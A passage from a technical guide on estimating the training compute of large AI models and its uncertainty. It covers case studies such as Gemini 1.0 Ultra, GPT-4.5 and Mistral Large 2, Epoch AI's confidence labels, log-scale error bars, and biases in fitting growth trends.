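Widening also works badly when the gap comes from two incompatible reports, such as different chip counts for the same run. The widened bell curve for the first example puts 42% of the probability between 3.0e25 and 8.0e25 FLOP, a range that is unlikely under either report. A linear pool, which keeps the reports separate, puts only 17% there.

The estimator can then report "2e25 ×/÷ 2 with 70% probability, or 1.2e26 ×/÷ 2 with 30%". The chance that the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP is about 20%, and nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate. Anyone who later learns the true chip count can drop the wrong estimate without redoing the rest.

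### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google has not published the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023. The background text of a forecasting question reportedly put Epoch AI's estimate at 9e25 FLOP in February 2024. A SemiAnalysis chart published in June 2024 put it at about 7e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 5.0e25 FLOP.

The highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest. If each had a range of ×/÷ 2, the gap would be only 1.0 combined sigma, so the figures don't conflict. But they show that estimates based on the same public facts can differ by a factor of nearly two.

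Google trained the model on TPUv4s, its own AI chips, which it installs in pods of 4,096. One estimate, attributed to SemiAnalysis, is 14 pods, or about 57,000 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported 77,000 chips for the Gemini effort, which may include some that Google didn't use for this run. A TPUv4 peaks at 2.75e14 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation 57,000 chips would perform 1.6e25 FLOP a month and 77,000 would perform 2.2e25. The difference in chip counts therefore explains a factor of 1.3 of the disagreement.

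Duration matters more. An online commenter found that the text of Epoch AI's calculation gave a duration of three to six months, while its code used one to six. For 66,000 chips at 49% utilisation, using the midpoint of each range on the log scale, one to six months (midpoint 2.4) gives 5.7e25 FLOP and three to six months (midpoint 4.2) gives 9.8e25 FLOP.

The choice of duration alone could account for almost all of the difference between Epoch AI's old and new figures, although no public evidence shows that it did. An estimator trying to improve on 5.0e25 should look for evidence of the run's start and end dates before investigating the number of pods.

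### GPT-4.5

Epoch AI has published figures for GPT-4.5 that imply very different amounts of training compute. Its threshold list gives 6.4e25 FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. Its page on OpenAI's spending gives the chip count and duration behind the earlier hardware-time estimate of 2.6e26 FLOP ×/÷ 2.1. Epoch AI explicitly gives those inputs for GPT-4.5 and explains that it had more evidence about the cluster and duration than about the FLOP.

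The hardware-time estimate is about four times the figure in the list. The conflict test gives a gap of only 1.3 combined sigmas, because a benchmark estimate has a range of ×/÷ 5. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

At the central chip count and duration, 6.4e25 FLOP would imply a utilisation of under 10% of the chips' peak speed. Even with 40,000 chips for 90 days, the lowest figures Epoch AI considered likely, utilisation would be 21%. Utilisation that low may be possible in a large pre-training run but would be unusual for an experienced developer, so the benchmark figure is probably too low.

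Pooling the two estimates gives 2.0e26 FLOP ×/÷ 2.0, with 82% of the weight on the hardware estimate. Whether to use the pooled estimate or the benchmark estimate alone matters for legal purposes, because the pooled estimate gives a 96% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP and the benchmark estimate gives about 32%.

Other evidence points the same way but adds less than it seems to:

- **Comparison with GPT-4.** Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* suggests about ten times GPT-4's compute, from five times the parameters and twice the data, which would be 2.1e26 FLOP. It says that this isn't based on released numbers. It also suggests about 600 billion active parameters, only twice the 280 billion usually quoted for GPT-4. With twice GPT-4's data, that gives 9.4e25 FLOP.
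- **Cost.** When discussing GPT-5, Epoch AI uses an illustrative figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training. At $2.12 per H100-hour and 39% utilisation, this buys 1.3e26 FLOP, which is twice the list's figure and half the cluster estimate.

Epoch AI based its chip count on one Microsoft site in Arizona. But in *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI had to train across several. Including chips at other sites would raise the estimate, while slower connections between clusters could reduce utilisation and lower it.

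### GPT-5 and firm comparisons

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute than GPT-5", though it says the exact numbers are uncertain. A comparison can be more certain than either estimate if the gap is large or if the main errors affect both estimates equally.

Suppose GPT-4.5 used 2.0e26 FLOP ×/÷ 2 and GPT-5 used 5e25 ×/÷ 3 (the GPT-5 figure is assumed for illustration). The gap is 1.8 combined sigmas, so there is a 96% chance that GPT-5 used less. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the estimator used the same utilisation guess for both models, the probability rises to 99%. But with the list's estimate of 6.4e25 ×/÷ 5 for GPT-4.5 and independent errors, the probability is only 58%. Confidence that GPT-5 used less therefore depends on trusting the hardware evidence for GPT-4.5.

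Epoch AI's own argument is mostly about OpenAI's incentives. It estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it calls this a rough estimate from limited data. Applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, so it probably scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

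Hardware limits rule out some of the alternatives. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips, while a pre-training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed 800,000 H100s for months. That rules out a GPT-5 as large as OpenAI's earlier jumps between generations would suggest, but not one slightly larger than GPT-4.5.

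The comparison also holds only for the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Synthetic data could also reverse the order. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, and the definition adds the large model's training compute to the smaller model's, the smaller model will always have the higher total.

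### Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the French developer Mistral AI's first Mistral Large model from its reported training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company. The result, 1.1e25 FLOP, is only 10% above the EU's threshold. If Mistral paid half of Scaleway's price, the same money would have bought 2.2e25 FLOP. If it paid 15% more than Scaleway's price, or if 15% of the money was spent on something else, the model would be below the threshold.

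Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large 2, which draws partly on information about the first model, is 2.1e25 FLOP. Public weights allow a further check. The model has 123 billion parameters, all of them active, so this estimate implies:

2.1e25 / (6 × 1.23e11) = 2.8e13, or about 28 trillion tokens

That is possible, but it is nearly twice the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B at about the same time. With 15 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 2 would have used 1.1e25 FLOP, so knowing the actual token count would resolve the disagreement.

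Mistral later published an environmental study of the model instead, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the main result of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". The period is confusing because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only about six months before January 2025. The total also combines emissions from training and use.

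Emissions are a poor guide to compute because they depend on how the electricity was generated. An estimator who doesn't know where Mistral trained the model could be wrong by a factor of ten. At 40% utilisation on H100s, 2.1e25 FLOP takes 14.6 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 19 gigawatt-hours. Generating that electricity from natural gas would emit 9,300 tonnes of CO₂, at the 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. France's mostly nuclear grid would emit about 950 tonnes, at roughly 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour.

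### When developers disclose more later

The best way to test an estimate is to compare it with a later disclosure, but few disclosures are complete enough for this. Llama 3.1 405B is an exception. The SemiAnalysis chart that included Gemini 1.0 Ultra also put the Llama model, then unreleased, at about 5e25 FLOP. Meta's published details give 3.8e25, so the chart was too high by a factor of 1.3. This is a good result for a forecast, but the error for Gemini could easily be larger because Google had said less about its plans than Meta had.

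Epoch AI inferred from benchmarks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6e25 FLOP. We can check this against a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The earlier calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used almost the same phrase and gave a central value of 3.3e25 FLOP. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because any benchmark estimate between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP would have been consistent with the remark.

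A disclosure can also raise new doubts without settling the old ones. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP, based on hardware, training time and statements from xAI and Elon Musk, and labels the estimate high-precision in its list. Musk later told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* describes that as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which suggests 3 trillion for Grok 3, presumably counting inactive parameters.

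If xAI trained Grok 3 on 50 trillion tokens, 4.6e26 FLOP would require 1.5 trillion active parameters, or half the model's total. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 6% of its parameters for each token. Grok 3 may have had an unusual design, xAI may have trained it on far more than 50 trillion tokens, or the compute estimate may be too high. Musk's figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

The most useful disclosures of 2026 came from share listings. MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January and had to report their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over 12 months. Final training runs can't cost more than the whole R&D compute budget, so these amounts are upper limits on the cost of each company's final runs in that period.

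The existing estimates pass this check easily, but it would catch only large errors. Based on the shares of spending that Denain and Wu calculated for final runs, the compute estimates for MiniMax would have to be more than 4 times too high, and those for Z.ai more than 8 times, before the final runs cost more than the entire budget. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. They expect more evidence of this kind when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public.

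## Assign a confidence label

Epoch AI labels most of the thousands of records in its database Confident, Likely or Speculative to indicate how uncertain they are. Anyone who adds a record has to choose one of these labels, which users of the figures then have to convert back into an error range.

### What the labels mean

Epoch AI defines each label as a 90% interval. The factors are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and they convert to standard deviations in the usual way. The last column applies each label to GPT-4's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP.

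| Label | 90% factor range | Sigma | Factor range holding about two-thirds | 90% range around 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ×/÷ 3 | 0.29 | ×/÷ 2 | 7.0e24 to 6.3e25 |
| Likely | ×/÷ 10 | 0.61 | ×/÷ 4 | 2.1e24 to 2.1e26 |
| Speculative | ×/÷ 31 | 0.91 | ×/÷ 8 | 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 |

On its data download page, Epoch AI rounds 31 to 30, which makes no practical difference. But it also describes records there as accurate within these factors, without mentioning the 90% confidence level. A reader could mistake the factors for hard limits, when up to one record in ten may fall outside them.

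In precision weighting, an estimate labeled Confident gets 4.4 times the weight of one labeled Likely and nearly ten times the weight of one labeled Speculative.

### How to choose a label

The label depends on which inputs are uncertain and how much they could change the result. Epoch AI labels a record Confident if the developer reports the compute, parameter count and dataset size. It also uses this label if it had to calculate the compute but the developer published every input, including the number format and utilisation.

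A record can still be Confident if utilisation is the only guess, because even a cautious range for it is only ×/÷ 1.7.

The documentation's example of Likely is MedBERT, the medical language model whose missing hardware details could change the compute by a factor of 4. The choice between Likely and Confident is close here. Assuming one extreme could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4, which is more than Confident allows. Taking the midpoint on the log scale limits the error from these details to a factor of 2. Combining this with ×/÷ 1.7 for utilisation gives ×/÷ 2.4, which would fit Confident.

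The Speculative label is for estimates based almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs. Developers sometimes reveal only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. If "trillions" means 2 to 20 trillion tokens, that input alone has a range of ×/÷ 3.2.

The documentation labels GPT-4 Speculative, as an example, because the chip count and duration come from second-hand reports. But a table of models that Epoch AI published in 2026 labels it Likely, which seems more reasonable. If the leaked figures are right, the main uncertainty is utilisation, and the estimate is accurate to about ×/÷ 1.7. The wider range allows for the leak being wrong, but it's hard to believe the chip count is off by a factor of ten, because OpenAI would then have used 2,500 or 250,000 A100s instead of 25,000.

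The most reliable approach is to calculate a numeric range first and then choose the narrowest label that contains it. A benchmark estimate with a range of ×/÷ 5 would be labeled Likely. Rounding up to the label's range loses information, since a range of ×/÷ 3.2 becomes ×/÷ 10, which is twice as wide on a log scale. But rounding up also partly offsets people's habit of stating ranges that are too narrow.

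### One label for three numbers

Each record has one confidence label covering training compute, parameters and dataset size. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, the label describes the most uncertain of the three, ignoring any that are empty. The most uncertain is usually compute, because errors in the parameter and token counts both affect it.

When a field other than compute is the most uncertain, the label overstates the error in compute. Suppose a developer publishes its chip-hours and utilisation, so the compute is accurate to ×/÷ 1.2, but the dataset size is a guess with a range of ×/÷ 8. The record would be labelled Likely, and anyone who converted that label to a sigma would give the compute a range of ×/÷ 10.

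Even the Confident label, which allows an error of a factor of 3, can be far too wide. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the notes in Epoch AI's record give 7.7e23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4e23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%. The recorded value of 8.1e23 is about midway between them. The notes support a much narrower range than the label, so it's worth reading them for any model that matters to the analysis.

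Many confidence labels don't describe a compute estimate. Of the 3,731 records that the guide counts, 3,535 have a label but only 1,429 have a compute figure, so at least 2,106 have a label without one. One of these is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the 2026 table marks Confident. Anyone calculating the share of compute estimates marked Confident has to remove these records first.

### What the labels meant before June 2024

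The labels are older than the intervals. Until October 2023 the column was called "Epistemic status", and Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier version of the documentation, defined its values by the assumptions behind an estimate:

| Label | Earlier definition |
|---|---|
| Confident | Authors or other sources reported all the inputs, and Epoch AI made no significant assumptions |
| Likely | Epoch AI assumed some inputs, but most key information was available and similar systems offered an easy comparison |
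| Speculative | Epoch AI made several assumptions that could be wrong |

The guide also had two labels with no error range. "Unverified" marked new entries that the database manager hadn't reviewed, and "Wrong" marked entries with known mistakes.

On 19 June 2024 Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. The old and new definitions can give the same record different labels. A guessed utilisation is an assumption about an input, so it could have made a record Likely under the old definition, even though it changes the compute estimate by less than a factor of 2. A single guess about the number of training tokens could change the estimate by a factor of 10.

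The changelog records the new definition but no review of existing labels. A label on a record from before June 2024 may therefore describe how many assumptions Epoch AI made, so converting it to a sigma is less reliable.

### High-precision and Low-precision

Epoch AI uses another set of labels for its list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It labels nine models High-precision, 14 Low-precision and ten Speculative. Most High-precision estimates come from parameter and token counts, and most Low-precision ones come from benchmarks, costs or second-hand hardware reports. But the method doesn't always determine the label. Aramco Metabrain AI is Low-precision, although its estimate also comes from a parameter count and dataset size.

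The list gives no factor ranges for these labels, but many of the same models appear in the 2026 table with database labels:

| Model | Label in the 10^25 list | Compute in the list | Label in the 2026 table | Compute in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | High-precision | 3.8e25 | Confident | 3.8e25 |
| Grok-2 | High-precision | 3.0e25 | Confident | 3.0e25 |
| Grok-3 | High-precision | 4.6e26 | Likely | 3.5e26 |
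| GPT-4 | Low-precision | 2.1e25 | Likely | 2.1e25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Low-precision | 2.1e25 | Likely | 2.1e25 |
| GPT-4.5 | Low-precision | 6.4e25 | Likely | 3.8e26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Low-precision | 3.6e25 | Speculative | 2.7e25 |
| o1 | Speculative | None | Unknown | None |

High-precision roughly matches Confident. Low-precision usually matches Likely when the estimate came from hardware or cost, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low-precision estimate came from benchmarks and is labeled Speculative in the table. That label seems too pessimistic, because the tests on held-out models support a range of about ×/÷ 5 for benchmark estimates.

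"Speculative" has two meanings. In the database, it means a range of ×/÷ 31 around a compute estimate. In the list, it means that Epoch AI thinks the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP but can't say by how much, and eight of the ten Speculative models have no estimate. Matching the two sets of labels by name would therefore give a range to models that have no estimate.

The 2026 table is also more recent, and some of its compute figures have changed. GPT-4.5's, for example, is almost six times higher than in the list. The new figure falls within the earlier hardware-time range of 1.2e26 to 5.5e26 FLOP, although it may rely on the same evidence about OpenAI's chips.

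### Words or numbers

"Likely" is an awkward name for a range of ×/÷ 10, because someone who reads "GPT-4: 2.1e25 FLOP, Likely" could easily conclude that the figure is probably correct. The label only means that the true value is probably within a factor of ten of that figure. People also disagree about how probable "likely" is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, deals with this by assigning probabilities to its terms, and defines "likely" as at least 66%.

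The IPCC also separates confidence, which reflects how strong the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree, from likelihood, which is the probability of a result. Epoch AI's old definitions were closer to confidence and its current ones are closer to likelihood, but the labels are the same.

The error range and the source of a training compute estimate are both useful. For GPT-4, a record such as "2.1e25 ×/÷ 3, mostly from one leak" gives both, while a single label has to blend them.

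A label can also omit some of what an analyst knows. The 2026 table lists GPT-5 at 6.6e25 FLOP, labeled Speculative, and GPT-4.5 at 3.8e26 FLOP, labeled Likely. If the errors are independent, the ranges for these labels imply only a 76% chance that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers this "very likely" because of evidence about OpenAI's incentives and hardware, which the labels don't reflect.

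Labels are still convenient for filtering thousands of records, and they avoid false precision when nobody has worked out a careful range. For a model that matters individually, a numeric range is better. Epoch AI's data, as republished on DataHub, has separate columns for the lower and upper bounds on training compute.

### How to test the labels

Anyone can test the labels' calibration by collecting models whose developers disclosed their compute after Epoch AI had estimated it, and checking what share of the true values falls within each label's range. That share should be at least 90% for every label, and higher for Confident, because that label also covers records with almost no error.

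Twenty models per label would be enough to find a serious problem. If a label's ranges contained the true value only 70% of the time, at least 18 of the 20 ranges would contain it in about 4% of tests.

Very wide ranges would pass this test easily, so the width of a range matters too. *AI Calibration Training*, an online quiz about AI facts, asks players for 90% ranges and rewards narrow ones that contain the answer. If nearly all Speculative estimates turned out to be within a factor of 10, Epoch AI could have labelled them Likely.

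Epoch AI's leave-one-out test of benchmark estimates is a small version of this. Five of the seven estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true compute and all seven were within a factor of 10, which suggests that benchmark estimates should be labeled Likely, not Confident. Seven cases are weak evidence, however, because ranges that contained the truth only 80% of the time would still contain all seven values in about one test in five.

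Under the older guide, reviewers also compare a new entry with similar models, and Epoch AI asks them to verify values more precisely when the label is more confident. The database manager arranges periodic spot checks. Reviews and spot checks can catch a wrong number, but they don't measure how often the true value falls within the range.

Testing the labels against later disclosures would probably make them look more reliable than they are. Developers that eventually publish their compute may also have revealed more beforehand, which would have made their compute easier to estimate. The test would be less informative about models whose compute is never disclosed, where the ranges matter most.

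Revised estimates could provide more cases. The table shows that Epoch AI lowered its figure for Grok-3 by a factor of 1.3 and raised its figure for GPT-4.5 by a factor of 5.9. The GPT-4.5 revision would have counted as a miss under a Confident label but not under a Likely one. Revisions are weaker evidence than disclosures because the new figure could also be wrong.

### What happens to the labels when others reuse the data

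Other publishers often lose part of the labels' meaning when they reuse the estimates. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which presents a chart based on Epoch AI's data, describes the figures as estimates "albeit with some uncertainty". The same description covers Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameter and token counts Meta published, and GPT-4, whose inputs leaked.

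DataHub keeps the Confidence column but describes it only as the "confidence level of the data entries". A user who downloads the data there can't tell from this description that "Likely" means an uncertainty of a factor of ten.

*Data Dictionary*, the documentation for a dataset of historical AI models, converts Confident to "high", Likely to "medium", and both Speculative and Unknown to "low". It treats the label as a rating of the compute estimate alone, so a model with well-documented compute could get a poor rating because its dataset size was guessed. It leaves the rating blank when a record has no compute figure, since the label then describes something else.

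Anyone republishing the data could prevent most of this confusion by adding a column with the factor (3, 10 or 31) and a note that the range applies to the most uncertain of the three fields.

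## Plot and report ranges on a log scale

Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis because models differ by many orders of magnitude. Factor ranges are also easiest to draw on a logarithmic axis.

### Draw the error bar

An error bar is a line from the low end of a range to the high end, with a marker at the central value. For an estimate of 2e25 FLOP ×/÷ 3, the ends are 6.7e24 and 6.0e25. The same bar looks like this on the two kinds of axis:

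```
Log axis
                |---------o---------|
+-------------------+-------------------+
1e24              1e25                1e26

Linear axis
   |------o-------------------|
+---------+---------+---------+---------+
0       2e25      4e25      6e25      8e25
```

Each arm is 0.48 units long on the log axis. On the linear axis, the upper arm is 4.0e25 FLOP long and the lower arm is 1.3e25 FLOP long. For any range ×/÷ k, the upper arm on a linear axis is k times as long as the lower one.

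Many plotting programs require the arm lengths in the original units, even when the axis is logarithmic. The estimator would enter 1.3e25 for the lower arm and 4.0e25 for the upper. Entering 1.3e25 for both makes the upper arm less than half as long as the lower one on a log axis. Entering 4.0e25 for both puts the low end below zero, where a log axis can't show it. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, found a similarly lopsided bar in a published biology chart with a log axis.

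### Say what the bar means

A caption should state how much probability the bar holds, what the central marker is, and how the estimator got both. Without the first, a reader can't tell which of these bars they are looking at, although all four describe the same estimate:

| Probability inside the bar | Factor | Range around 2e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (one sigma) | ×/÷ 1.95 | 1.0e25 to 3.9e25 |
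| 80% | ×/÷ 2.35 | 8.5e24 to 4.7e25 |
| 90% | ×/÷ 3 | 6.7e24 to 6.0e25 |
| 95% | ×/÷ 3.7 | 5.4e24 to 7.4e25 |

The notation doesn't settle it either. Limpert and Stahel use a times-divide sign for one standard deviation, so they would write this estimate as 2e25 times-divide 1.95. Readers don't reliably guess the meaning. When biology students described error bars in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 27% mentioned standard deviations, 6% standard errors and 2% confidence intervals. Another 8% wrongly thought the bars showed outliers.

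A good caption for the example would be "Median and 90% range, from chip count, training time and an assumed utilisation of 30–50%". Epoch AI's caption for a chart projecting the number of models above 10^26 FLOP gives the level as 80% and lists the inputs behind the shaded area: hardware price-performance, training duration and the distribution of compute across models. It also helps to say which uncertainties the range leaves out.

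Two significant digits are enough for most estimates. Rounding to two digits changes a figure by at most 5%, much less than a factor of 3. Rounding to one digit can change it by up to a third and can move a model across a legal threshold, since 9.6e24 becomes 1e25. Calculations should keep the unrounded figures until the end.

### Models with only a bound

If a model's training compute is only known to exceed some value, the chart should show an arrow pointing up from that value, with no central marker. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's o1 used more than 10^25 FLOP but gives no estimate, so o1's arrow would start at 10^25. An upper bound gets an arrow pointing down. If both bounds are known but no evidence favours any value between them, a plain bar without a marker is more accurate than a bar with a point in the middle.

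Epoch AI's interactive charts show only models with an estimate of the plotted quantity, so o1 wouldn't appear on a chart of training compute. The largest closed models are among the most likely to be left out, and a trend fitted without them may be too flat. Treating a lower bound of 10^25 FLOP as an exact value would also be wrong. Censored regression, which can use "at least 10^25 FLOP" as data, avoids both mistakes.

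### The centre of a wide range

Suppose an estimator knows only a 90% range of 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. The ordinary midpoint is 5.05e25, which is about half the high end but about 50 times the low end. The geometric midpoint, or the midpoint on a log scale, is 1e25, a factor of ten from each end. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) illustrate this in *Analyzing lognormal data* with 2 and 8, which have an ordinary midpoint of 5 but a geometric midpoint of 4, because doubling 4 gives 8 and halving it gives 2.

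If the distribution is log-normal, the geometric midpoint is also the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The ordinary midpoint of this range would be too high 88% of the time. The choice hardly matters for narrow ranges. Motulsky and colleagues cite suggested cut-offs below which log-normal and normal distributions look nearly the same. These cut-offs correspond to 90% ranges of about ×/÷ 1.35 to ×/÷ 1.5.

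Some ranges are lopsided even on a log scale, so their midpoint is the wrong centre. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5e25 to 2e26, with a central estimate of 1.5e26, which is above the geometric midpoint of 1.0e26. A chart should plot the point at 1.5e26 and make the error bar longer below it than above.

### The median and the mean

The mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median, because a value ten times too low takes away much less than a value ten times too high adds. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* gives the formula, which becomes this when sigma is in base-10 units:

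Mean = median × exp((2.303 × sigma)² / 2)

| Label with this sigma | Sigma | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 1.25 | 63% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 2.7 | 76% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 9 | 85% |

The median is the better summary of one model's compute, but totals should be calculated from means. If ten models are each estimated at 1e25 FLOP ×/÷ 10, their medians add up to 1e26, but the expected total is 2.7e26. If the errors are independent, even the median of the total is about 2e26, because one or two of the ten models will probably be far above their estimates. Motulsky and colleagues note that a sum of log-normal variables isn't itself log-normal, so simulation is the easiest way to get the range of a total.

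The same applies to expected costs and energy use. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a 2e25 FLOP training run costs $28 million and uses about 18 gigawatt-hours, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the compute estimate is uncertain by ×/÷ 10, the expected cost is $74 million and the expected energy use is 48 gigawatt-hours.

But the mean of a Speculative estimate is hard to trust. About two-thirds of it comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where the run may be too large for any cluster the developer could have used. Cutting off that 5% lowers the mean from 9 times the original median to about 3 times. An estimator should therefore look for hard upper bounds before adding up Speculative estimates.

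### Errors and trend lines

Analysts measure how fast training compute grows by plotting its base-10 logarithm against release date and fitting a straight line. A slope of 0.6 per year means compute multiplies by 10^0.6, or about 4, each year.

Random errors in the estimates make this slope less certain but don't bias it, since they push it up as often as down. Suppose 20 models are spread evenly over five years, the true growth is fourfold a year, and the models' true compute scatters around the trend with a sigma of 0.4. With perfect estimates, the 90% interval on the growth factor would be about 3.2–5.0. Errors of ×/÷ 3 would widen it to about 3.0–5.3, and errors of ×/÷ 10 to about 2.7–6.0.

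Random errors in compute bias the fitted line when compute is on the horizontal axis, as in a chart of test scores against compute. The errors spread the points sideways, which flattens the line. If the true values have a sigma of 1 and the errors a sigma of 0.61, the fitted slope will be about 27% too shallow.

Errors that drift with time are worse for growth rates. Benchmark estimates can drift upward because newer models need less compute for the same score. Suppose the overestimate grows steadily from nothing to a factor of 3 over three years:

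| Year | True compute (FLOP) | Overestimate | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0e25 | 1 | 1.0e25 |
| 1 | 4.0e25 | 1.44 | 5.8e25 |
| 2 | 1.6e26 | 2.08 | 3.3e26 |
| 3 | 6.4e26 | 3 | 1.9e27 |

The cube root of 3 is 1.44, so the apparent growth is 4 × 1.44 = 5.8-fold a year. Extending this line three more years would give a prediction nine times too high. The error shrinks in a longer series. If these are the last three years of an eight-year series with no earlier drift and evenly spaced models, the fitted growth factor is only about 1.12 times too high.

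Drift can also make growth look slower than it is. When the number format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers if the chip is fast at them. If developers switched to 8-bit training without saying so, hardware-time estimates for recent models could be too low by a factor of 2. If that error built up over three years, true growth of 4x per year would look like 3.2x.

### How Epoch AI fits its trends

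Epoch AI computes the intervals in its trend studies by bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of models at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and fits the trend line again. After hundreds of rounds, the spread of the slopes gives the interval.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the study for which the database was created, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) also multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found when they estimated a few models' compute in two ways. This noise is smaller than the error that a Confident label now allows. It also counts some of the error twice, because bootstrapping already captures the scatter from random errors in the recorded figures. Epoch AI's later trend pages describe bootstrapping without the extra noise, which is reasonable for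 random errors. Neither version can detect drift, because every resampled set draws on the same biased figures.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the length of the period. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period after February 2022, it found growth of 4.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

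The choice of which models to include can matter as much as the interval. The same study estimated growth since about 2018 among the ten largest models at any time. It found 4.2-fold growth a year when it excluded two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and a best fit of 3.3-fold when it included them. Epoch AI recommended summarising the overall evidence as "4-5x/year", which is more useful than any single fitted slope with its interval.

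Training compute is harder to estimate for models without published details. For a comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had left these estimates out of the original dataset because they were more speculative than most. Including them didn't noticeably change the results, so the conclusions don't depend on them. But the fit without them omits some of the leading closed models, so agreement between the two fits doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. It would also help to divide all 11 estimates by 2 and refit the lines to see whether the results change.

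That comparison found growth of 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold elsewhere. Epoch AI ran the fitting process 1,000 times, including the search for a date when the trend changed, and shaded the 90% intervals. It also reported that a simpler rule for choosing between types of trend line would have given 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold. That shrinks the gap between the two growth rates by more than half, so this check is at least as important as the shading.

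Anyone repeating such an analysis can use the "Training compute estimation method" field in Epoch AI's database to identify the benchmark estimates, then fit the trend with and without them.

### Picking the largest models

Choosing models for their high estimates favours overestimates. Suppose ten models each used 5e25 FLOP, and an analyst estimates each independently with an error of ×/÷ 3. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be around 1.4e26, or 2.8 times the true value, and a chart of record holders would show only that estimate.

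Taking the top ten models instead of the top one reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If 100 models have true compute with a sigma of 0.5, the ten highest estimates will be too high by an average factor of about 1.8 when the errors are ×/÷ 3, and 6.5 when they are ×/÷ 10. These figures assume that each estimate uses only evidence about that model. Multiplying in a good prior from similar models pulls the extreme estimates back towards the rest, which largely corrects the bias.

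If the size of the errors stays constant, selection raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope becomes too steep if estimates get less certain over time, as they might when developers disclose less. An increase in uncertainty from ×/÷ 3 to ×/÷ 10 over five years would multiply the apparent yearly growth factor by about 1.3 in this example.

Epoch AI uses the top ten partly because record holders alone give too little data. Sevilla and colleagues also warned that outliers tend to dominate trends in record-setting models. In the 2024 study, every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year for 2010 to May 2024. The cut-off therefore matters little, but all the lists rely on the same estimates, so they could share the same selection bias.

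### Question marks instead of error bars

Epoch AI's charts mark Speculative models with a small question mark instead of an error bar, to warn users that the figures aren't very precise. This is sensible for a chart of the whole database. Hundreds of overlapping bars would be unreadable, and even a Speculative bar would cover only about an eighth of an axis running from 10^2 to 10^27 FLOP. Bars based on the labels could also be misleading, since a label may describe the uncertainty in a model's dataset size rather than its compute.

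Question marks work less well on a chart of recent leading models. On an axis from 10^25 to 10^27, a range of ×/÷ 10 is as long as the whole axis, but a model labelled Likely gets no question mark. GPT-4.5 would look like an ordinary point, although Epoch AI's own figures for it have differed by a factor of six. With only a dozen or so models, the chart has room for an error bar on each, based on the evidence for that model.

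## Count the models above a threshold

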